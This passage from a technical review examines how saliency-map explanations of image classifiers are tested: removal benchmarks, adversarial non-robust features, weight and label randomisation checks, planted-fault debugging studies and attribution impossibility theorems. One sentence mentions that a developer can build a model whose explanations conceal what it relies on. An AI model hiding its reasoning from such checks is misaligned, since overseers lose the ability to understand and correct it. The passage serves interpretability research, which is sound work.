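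| Share removed | Random scattered pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The random rectangles look like a far better explanation only because a network can't reconstruct a large hole as easily as scattered dots. Filling removed pixels with the average of their neighbours doesn't solve this, because it restores isolated pixels almost perfectly but leaves a smear in a large hole. The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in ROAR may therefore come partly from removing whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had already reported in 2021 that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with those of Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations.

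Song and colleagues still consider ROAR and ROAD useful, but recommend publishing each map's roughness next to its score. Roughness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. Another control would be to apply each mask to a different picture. This keeps the mask's shape but removes its connection to the picture's content, so if a map scores no better on its own picture, its score comes from the mask's shape alone.

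### Mislabelled pictures that teach the right classes

All these tests are designed to avoid inputs that trigger unusual responses from the network. Fong and Vedaldi called artefacts informative but excluded them because pictures containing them almost never occur in normal operation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) casts doubt on this reasoning by showing that the patterns behind adversarial examples also occur in ordinary photographs.

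They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it stays correlated after the worst permitted alteration δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\, f(x)\bigr] \ge \rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma$$

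where ρ and γ are positive. Imagine a ripple, one grey level high, that is slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. It helps a classifier, but anyone who may change each pixel by two levels can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust. Ordinary training only rewards accuracy, so it has no reason to prefer a visible ear to an invisible ripple.

To test whether real datasets contain such features, they chose a random new class for each training picture and altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the picture with that class, so a person might see a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a fresh network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

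In a harder version, the new label depended on the original class, so every dog, for instance, got the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dog would give that wrong label to every dog in the test.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

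Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The fresh network could only have learned to recognise real cats from the faint patterns that had made other pictures count as "cat", so real photographs of cats must contain those patterns too. An adversarial picture may be extremely rare and still contain a common pattern, which weakens the case for dismissing every artefact as unrepresentative.

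The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't show that all artefacts contain patterns that help classify ordinary pictures. They mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything that works on ordinary pictures. The experiment also doesn't show which kind the swirls on Fong and Vedaldi's cup belong to, because those came from blending a picture with a filling. The same procedure could settle this if many such pictures were labelled with the network's wrong answers and a new network were trained on them, then tested on ordinary photographs.

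*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested the non-robust features in other kinds of learning, including methods that train a network without labels, and found them much less useful there than ordinary features. They may therefore be shortcuts that suit one way of training a network, even if they predict labels.

### Useful artefacts

Buckner separates the question of whether a pattern predicts labels from the question of whether it is an artefact. An artefact in the scientific sense comes from the way an instrument or method interacts with its object. Buckner's examples include lens flares and the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples that appear beside a sharp jump in a signal when it is built from smooth waves. The ripples aren't in the original signal, but they reliably show where the jump is. A program could use them to find edges, but a physicist would be wrong to treat them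 as a property of the signal.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that some invisible patterns are useful, but not whether these patterns are real properties of cats or by-products of how networks process photographs. Buckner wants researchers to develop a theory of artefacts for deep learning that could distinguish the two.

An engineer can often explain a classifier without that theory. If the tomato sorter uses a ripple in everyday photographs, the ripple belongs in the explanation even if it is an artefact. The sorter's reliance on it becomes a problem when the engineer wants to learn about tomatoes, or when a new camera no longer produces the ripple.

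The engineer also cannot rely on simple transformations to remove artefacts. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner recounts that removing noise or rotating the picture defeated some early attacks, especially ones like the altered panda. Researchers soon found nonsense images and meaningless patches that still worked after such transformations. Jitter and smoothing may likewise exclude fragile artefacts but not more robust ones.

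### Whether a smooth mask hides the network's reasons

Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods with built-in assumptions meant to make explanations look better "actually hide" features that the network uses for prediction. Their examples include SmoothGrad, but the same criticism applies to the smoothness penalty on deletion masks. If a network relies on faint ripples and the penalty forces every mask into a neat blob, the mask may look meaningful to people only because the penalty rules out other shapes.

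Chang and colleagues found that a stronger smoothness penalty removed more artefacts, but that a very strong one risked removing real signal too. Benchmark scores can't rule out such a loss, because ROAR and ROAD tend to give smooth maps higher scores regardless of what the maps reveal about the network.

A smoothness penalty restricts the outline of a mask but not the content of the region inside it. A mask that keeps a cat's face also keeps every invisible ripple on it, and a mask that blurs the face removes most of the ripples along with the whiskers. The measured effect on the score is therefore genuine in both cases. The penalty mainly excludes patterns that the search would otherwise add, such as the dark marks in the sky. Those marks were not in the photograph, so they can't be why the network classified it as it did.

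This reply works for the claim that a region matters, but not for what people usually infer from it. Someone who sees a neat mask over a patch of rot will assume that the network recognised the rot by its colour and shape, as a person would, but the mask is not evidence of that. The engineer can check by blurring the patch so slightly that a person hardly notices. If the "spoiled" score collapses, the network was relying on fine detail, although the blurred image is also an altered input and may cause an unusual response.

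The smoothness penalty can also hide evidence that is spread thinly over the whole picture, since no compact region contains it. Varying the penalty and the filling together helps to reveal such evidence. Chang and colleagues found that masks made with the adversarial network's fillings had only a few small artefacts without any smoothness penalty, while masks made with an average-colour filling needed much more smoothing to keep artefacts out. A more realistic filling therefore lets the engineer relax the penalty and see whether new regions appear. If they do, and they still matter with a different filling, the smooth mask was probably hiding evidence.

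Ilyas and colleagues think the lasting solution is to change the network. They rebuilt each training picture so that it kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Ordinary training on these pictures produced an accurate and fairly robust classifier. A smooth map of such a classifier should hide less, because it has fewer invisible features to rely on.

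## Testing whether an explanation depends on what the model learned

A randomisation test destroys what the network has learned, either by making its weights random or by training it on random labels. Unlike a removal test, it leaves the picture unchanged. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests of this kind in 2018, and several popular explanation methods failed them.

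### Random weights and random labels

The first test measures how similar a trained network's saliency map for a picture is to the map for the same picture after some of the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. The cascading version randomises the layers one after another, from the layer that computes the logits down towards the pixels, and draws a new map at each step until no trained weights are left. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others.

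For the second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7. They trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures. The network could only do this by memorising the pictures, and its answers on new pictures were no better than guesses. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

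The largest experiment used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and randomised its weights in 17 stages. The researchers also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They ran the label test only on these small networks.

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity:

- Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, from the strongest evidence against the class to the strongest evidence for it.
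- The same correlation without signs, so that strong evidence for and against the class ranks equally high.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps.
- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

To calibrate the measures, they compared the maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average scores were all within 0.005 of zero. They didn't set a passing score for the methods.

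### What passed and what failed

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, and became more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Changed, but still marked most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Kept the object's outline but not the signs | Kept the digit's outline, but signs changed |

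Guided Backpropagation's failure is the clearest result. It fits Nie and colleagues' finding that this method roughly rebuilds the picture even when the filters are random. In a further test on a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the method's maps for the trained network and for a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the least sensitive to randomisation, and their maps looked the most like the output of an edge detector. When the researchers blacked out everything in a picture except its edges, these methods gave nearly the same maps. Resemblance to an edge detector's output is weak evidence of a fault on its own because, as one of the paper's reviewers pointed out, networks do use edges. But a map of the edges that a particular network uses should change when that network's weights change.

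Guided Grad-CAM also failed the weight test, but this result is less certain. The method multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so its output should change when the Grad-CAM map does. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' submitted draft noticed that its Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps beside them. The Guided Grad-CAM maps were not blank even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero, which suggests a programming error. The final paper reports the same failure.

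Another reviewer doubted the label test because the features that help a network memorise a picture may also help it classify the picture. Even a faithful map could then stay the same. An unchanged map is therefore stronger evidence against a method in the weight test than in the label test.

### Why some maps look right with the wrong signs

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation between the original maps and those from the randomised network stayed high when the researchers used absolute values, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

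To find the cause, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one picture *x*, pixel by pixel, by two random vectors *u* and *v*, which stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks. Any similarity between $x \odot u$ and $x \odot v$ must come from the picture. They found that the picture's structure dominates both products, especially when many of its pixels are zero.

A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a share *p* of the pixels is white and the rest are black, stored as zero. Every black pixel gets a score of zero in both maps, so without signs the white pixels take the top places in both rankings. Their order among themselves is unrelated, but the rank correlation for a large picture is still

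$$\rho = \frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p)+p^2}$$

If 20% of the pixels are white, roughly as in a handwritten digit, the correlation between the two maps is 0.98 when signs are ignored. When signs are included, it is zero on average, because about half of the white pixels drop to the bottom of each ranking, and the ones that drop in one map are unrelated to the ones that drop in the other. If every pixel is white, the correlation is zero even when signs are ignored. This supports the second reviewer's view that the real problem with these methods is that they treat the value zero specially.

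In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found the same effect of multiplying by the input. They also repeated the tests on text and found that the conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

Integrated Gradients depends on the weights, since randomising them scrambles the signs. But anyone who displays the map without signs loses much of that information and may mistake the outline of the bird for the network's evidence.

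### When the task hides the difference

A good method can also fail this test because of the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that an MNIST picture shows only a digit on a black background. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit, so a correct map for that network would look much the same. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where most pictures show one centred object that matches the label.

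They therefore designed tasks on which a trained network and a random one should respond to different things:

- **Missing halves.** Half of the digits lacked their lower part, and the network had to say which ones. For a complete digit, the Guided Backpropagation map of this network clearly differed from that of a random one.
- **Added shapes.** Some pictures contained a rectangle or a circle as well as the digit. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object the network needed.
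- **Pairs of photographs.** Each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only one of them determined the label. After training, the maps highlighted only the espresso. The maps of a random network, and of one without training on this task, highlighted both.

Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps by eye, but the differences they describe are large enough to show that Guided Backpropagation sometimes depends on what a network has learned. This fits the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which training can remove irrelevant parts of the picture from the map. But the 2018 result still holds for ordinary photographs, so someone who sees a Guided Backpropagation map of a bird can't tell whether it came from a trained network. The new tasks also test whether a map highlights the right object, not whether it shows which class the object supports, and Guided Backpropagation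 maps barely change from one class to another.

Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model. But both methods they examined passed the test when it was done carefully, so they conclude that it may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

Results also vary with the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each on three networks that locate objects in pictures. They judged the maps of 15 detections by eye and found that the outcome depended more on the network than on the method. All four methods did well on a network called EfficientDet-D0, while both versions of Guided Backpropagation did badly on Faster R-CNN. Part of the reason is that Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLU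 units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method computes the plain gradient there.

### What survives in a half-random network

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from two conflicting test results. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in the weight test, but they clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a test that replaced patches of the picture with blurred copies and recorded how the classifier's probability changed.

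They trace part of the contradiction to the order of randomisation. After the first few steps of a cascade, the network consists of two parts:

$$f(x,\theta_R) = g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

Here φ is the lower layers, which are still trained, and *g* is the upper layers, whose weights $\theta_R$ are random. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the network can't either, whatever *g* does. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps similar.

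Binder and colleagues kept the trained layers of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised all the layers above it five times. The LRP maps kept many of their features. In a photograph of a golf course, the flagstick and the ball stayed relevant and the grass stayed irrelevant. Maps drawn for layer 12 already gave little relevance to uniform surfaces such as grass, so the pattern came at least partly from the trained lower layers.

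Residual networks pose another problem, because they pass each layer's input around the layer as well as through it. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. A faithful explanation should stay much the same if the network's outputs do.

This makes the independent version of the test hard to interpret. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied that version to a method that explains why a network places two inputs close together or far apart. Across 11 layers, the correlation with the original map ranged from 0.10 to 0.92. A correlation of 0.92 would be a bad sign if the network's output had changed completely, but a good one if it had barely changed. Researchers could settle this by reporting how much the output changed as well as how much the map changed.

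The argument about trained lower layers no longer applies at the end of the cascade, when no trained layers remain, so Guided Backpropagation's unchanged maps at that stage are still a failure. Its success in the blurring test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Song and colleagues found that other removal tests favour smooth maps whether or not those maps contain more information about the network, and the blurring test may have the same bias.

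### Why noise passes

Binder and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that a useless map can pass. They show this with SSIM, which multiplies two fractions for each small window of the maps. One fraction compares the average scores of the two maps, and the other compares their patterns:

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two maps' scores in the window, var is variance, cov is covariance, and *c* is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero, so this fraction and the whole product are close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM when the means are fixed and the covariance is not negative, so random noise gets the best possible result.

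In the 2018 calibration figures, two maps of random Gaussian noise had an average SSIM of 0.00023, so a program that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would pass almost perfectly. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks can resemble noise, so their good results may come partly from speckle. If the task and network allow a fair test, a method that claims to show what a network has learned must pass it, but passing is not enough to establish that claim.

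Methods can also pass after a small change. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changed gradient times input and LRP to use the gradients of all the logits, not just the chosen class, and set some features to zero as irrelevant. Both methods then passed. The changes may have improved the maps, but passing doesn't show that the network relied on the remaining pixels. The paper calls for subtler tests that disrupt the network less.

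Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised tests in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The first averages each map over several noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps, which reduces the advantage of methods that produce speckled maps. The second randomises the whole network at once, rather than layer by layer, and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it doesn't need a measure of similarity between maps. A program that returned pure noise would fail the second test, because its maps would be equally complex before and after randomisation. But the test assumes that a good explanation becomes more complex when the network is randomised, which may not hold for a method designed to produce smooth maps.

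### When the measures disagree

Whether Grad-CAM passed in 2018 already depended on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues count it as passing, but by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation did.

The disagreement is even sharper in Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*. They split a trained network into two parts whose weights are never negative and whose outputs differ by exactly the original score. They then adapted existing explanation methods to the split network. To test the results, they randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps. Lower values mean that a map changed more:

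| Method | HOG | Rank correlation with signs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (layer 26) | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.446 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Plain gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| SplitCAM (one version, layer 26) | 0.804 | 0.186 | 0.148 |

SplitLRP changed more than Integrated Gradients by SSIM, but hardly changed by rank correlation. The two measures can differ because a map can keep its pixels in the same order while its contrast changes. Zimmermann and Loho accept that SplitLRP is insensitive to these layers and attribute this to very large numbers in the split network, which outweigh the effect of the final weights. The trained lower layers would explain some similarity, but a rank correlation of 0.999 means that the layers that choose the class have almost no effect on the order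 of the pixels.

They also write that SplitCAM and a related method, SplitGrad, changed more than all the older methods. This is true only when the change is measured by SSIM. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients changed far more than either when it is measured by HOG.

The stage of the cascade matters as much as the measure. Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained a classifier to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves and tested two explanation methods on 40 pictures of apple leaves. They recorded the rank correlation with the original map:

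| Layers randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Last block as well | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Four more blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that much of a SmoothGrad map reflects the image's low-level structure, independently of what the classifier learned. The last two rows don't support this well, because the image was the same throughout and a map that mainly reflected it should have stayed much the same to the end. The high early values fit Binder and colleagues' account better, since most of the trained layers were still in place at that point.

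SmoothGrad is still a poor guide to why this network chose one disease over another, because most of its map remained after the network lost the layer that makes the choice. It otherwise looks better than Grad-CAM, because the highest point of its map fell on an estimated area of diseased tissue in 62% of the pictures, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. But Saini and Manikandan caution that diseased spots stand out in colour and texture, so a method that merely follows the image would often find them too.

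*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) tests a small transformer for medical images that produces its own map of 196 patches along with each answer. This map isn't a post-hoc explanation, but the weight test works the same way. After Angelakis randomised all the weights, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was −0.163, and their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, when chance alone would give about 0.10. The cosine similarity between the maps, averaged over 28 examples, was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure.

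The high cosine similarity arises because the map is smooth and has no negative values. If the scores in two unrelated maps vary independently by about 20% around the same average, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{1}{1+0.2^2} \approx 0.96$$

Integrated Gradients showed the reverse pattern on the same kind of network. Its cosine similarity was 0.628, the lowest of the six methods, but its top patches overlapped by 0.225, more than twice the chance level. Integrated Gradients therefore appears far more sensitive to the weights than the built-in map when measured by cosine similarity, but less sensitive when measured by the overlap of top patches.

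The right measure depends on how people will read the map. If the tomato farm's engineer looks only for the brightest spots, the measure should be how much the brightest pixels overlap. If the map shows evidence for "spoiled" in red and evidence against it in blue, the comparison has to take into account whether each pixel's value is positive or negative.

For any similarity measure, the engineer also needs to know what value unrelated networks would give, which isn't always zero. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that randomised versions of Faster R-CNN produced checkerboard patterns, which raised the SSIM even when the pattern had shifted across the picture. Comparing the maps of two separately randomised networks would show how much similarity comes from the method, the architecture and the picture alone. If the trained network's map is no closer to those two maps than they are to each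 other, its similarity to them is no evidence that the method ignores what the network learned.

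## Whether explanations help people predict and debug a model

A saliency map can depend on what a network has learned and still be useless to the person reading it. The most direct way to test whether explanations help is to plant a fault in a model. Researchers then know what is wrong, so they can check whether the explanations reveal the fault and whether people notice it.

### Planted faults

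Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault: a spurious cue, wrong training labels, random weights, and test pictures unlike the training data. For the spurious cue, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird was against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network sorted 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them into the matching class, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

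The maps from the 15 attribution methods tested did mark the background, but their SSIM scores depended on the target map used for comparison. When the target was the method's own map of the background without the animal, scores were between 0.78 and 0.98. This target is lenient, because a method that only redraws the picture would draw the same background with or without the animal. When the target gave all the importance to the background, VarGrad's score fell from 0.98 to 0.075, though most methods stayed above 0.5.

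To test whether the maps reveal wrong labels, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. They then compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map from a network trained on the same picture with its correct label. The two maps were similar for every method (SSIM of at least 0.73), so an engineer could hardly find mislabelled pictures by looking for odd maps. The maps may still be faithful, though, because the network may not have learned many of the wrong labels. It matched 93.2% of its training labels, and a network that ignored every flipped label would still match up to 90%. If the 93.2% includes the flipped labels, the network may have learned as few as a third of them, and a faithful map need not change for the others.

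The random-weight test confirmed that Guided Backpropagation and similar methods hardly depend on the upper layers. In the last test, the researchers compared maps of the same clothing pictures from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. For plain gradients, the SSIM was 0.70 but the rank correlation was 0.001. The maps looked alike although they ranked the pixels in unrelated orders, so someone who had loaded the wrong network might not notice.

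Next, 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings were:

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
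| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers also rejected the model with a random top layer and the one that received unfamiliar breeds. But they spotted these faults, and the wrong labels, mainly from the predictions. People most need an explanation when a model relies on a spurious background, because its predictions can look fine. Most testers of that model said the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on maps when they can't judge the predictions themselves.

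### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

An engineer who receives a faulty model usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore tested explanations with and without prior knowledge of the spurious cue a model had learned. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes. A model counted as faulty if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three cues.

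When a picture contained the tag, the faulty model's map usually marked it, but so did the normal model's map. The table gives the average SSIM between each map and an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
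| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, a highlighted tag was therefore almost no evidence that the model relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

The researchers also compared the two models' maps of ordinary pictures without the cue, the only maps an unsuspecting user would see. They concluded that these maps don't reveal the fault. The results for Guided Backpropagation support this, since the two models' maps were similar, with an SSIM of 0.75 on hand X-rays. The maps from the other three methods did differ, with an SSIM below 0.4. But a user has no normal model for comparison, and two normal models might differ just as much.

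Their study of 200 people is better evidence. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, and the researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, another saw the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, and a third saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as "stripes".

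| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV made people somewhat more doubtful of it, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3 while the normal model's stayed at 4. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model.

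Confirming a suspicion is much easier than discovering a fault. An engineer who suspects that the tomato sorter relies on the steel bench can choose photographs that show the bench and draw the map for "spoiled", which is roughly what Adebayo and colleagues recommend. The engineer could also test the suspicion without any explanation method, by putting good tomatoes on the bench and counting how many the sorter classifies as spoiled. The researchers verified their planted faults in much the same way.

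To discover the fault, the engineer has to come across a picture that contains the cue, notice that the map marks it, and realise that the cue shouldn't matter. The students in the husky experiment had an easy version of this task, because snow is easy to see and two of their ten pictures broke the pattern. A map helps much less when the cue is a blurred background, because it can mark the background but can't show that the classifier is responding to the blur.

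*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues. Both conclusions can be true if explanations contain traces of a cue that a measurement can detect but people overlook. None of these faults was intended to deceive, but a developer can also build a model whose explanations conceal what it uses.

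### Models with the same attribution and different behaviour

Some questions about a model have no answer in its attributions, however carefully people read them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** as with Integrated Gradients, the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, or its average output if there are several baseline inputs.
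- **Linear:** if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution that it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which divides up the output with Shapley values.

Suppose a tomato sorter's output *f*(*x*) depends on a single feature *x*, the darkness of a patch on the tomato. The tomato has *x* = 1, and the baseline is *x* = 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be *f*(1) − *f*(0).

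| "Spoiled" score | At *x* = 0 | At *x* = 1 | Attribution | At *x* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| min(2*x*, 3 − 2*x*) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| max(*x*, 1 − *x*/4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The first two sorters get the same attribution, but darkening the patch raises one score and lowers the other. The third behaves exactly like the first near *x* = 1, yet its attribution is zero. A feature can therefore have a positive attribution even when increasing it would lower the score, and a zero attribution even when changing it would affect the score.

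The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's score rises or falls as a feature increases, and has only the attribution to go on. The user's rule may involve chance, so let *h* be the probability that it gives the answer "falls" for a certain attribution. If a rising model and a falling model share that attribution, the rule is right about the rising one with probability 1 − *h* and about the falling one with probability *h*. These add up to one, so the rule's worst results on the two kinds of model satisfy

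$$\text{Specificity} \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}$$

Here specificity is the worst-case probability of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity is the same for a falling model. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both without any information about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two behaviours near the input, as long as the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood and the class of models is rich enough. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition because they can join one straight piece to another, as in the table.

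This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may rarely contain such awkward bends. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how accurately each method showed whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients had accuracy close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

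The image results are weaker evidence against saliency maps than they sound, because each "feature" was a single pixel, and people normally use a map to learn about a whole region, such as a patch of rot. The theorem also covers groups of features, but the experiments don't show how often saliency maps of real networks are misleading about regions.

Attributions still work for linear models despite the theorem, and the gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change to a feature matters. A SHAP value remains a valid share of the difference between the output and the baseline, but under the theorem it cannot be read as a prediction of what will happen when the feature changes. The theorem covers only complete and linear attributions, so it does not apply to deletion masks, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that these masks have no comparable guarantee.

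An engineer can also question the model directly. If there is a known limit on how steeply the score can change, a feature that matters must have a visible effect over at least some share *q* of the range tested. With *n* random tests, the probability of finding the effect is at least

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If *q* is 0.1, then 22 tests have a 90% chance of finding it. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, finding a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never raising a false alarm. That is practical for one well-defined question but not for exploring a whole picture pixel by pixel.

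### People who learn to predict a classifier

The larger husky experiment was one of three that Colin and colleagues ran, with 1,150 participants in total. They treated each participant as a meta-predictor, someone who tries to predict the classifier's output, and measured whether explanations helped.

In each of three training sessions, participants saw five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, explanations. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures without seeing explanations. Hiding the explanations matters because a map could reveal the answer, for example by being red for one class and blue for the other, without teaching anybody how the classifier works. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody gained from seeing the same pictures twice.

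The score after *K* training pictures is a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

Here $\psi^{(K)}$ is a person who trained with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ is one who trained on the same pictures without them. The correct answer is whatever the classifier *f* outputs, even if *f* is wrong. In the husky task, people who trained with Grad-CAM were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three sessions, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for those who trained without explanations. The overall utility is therefore about 1.34.

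In the second task, participants had to predict how a classifier would sort the leaves of two plant families, which look alike to non-experts. In the third, they had to predict when a classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes in ImageNet photographs, which it often did.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
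| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
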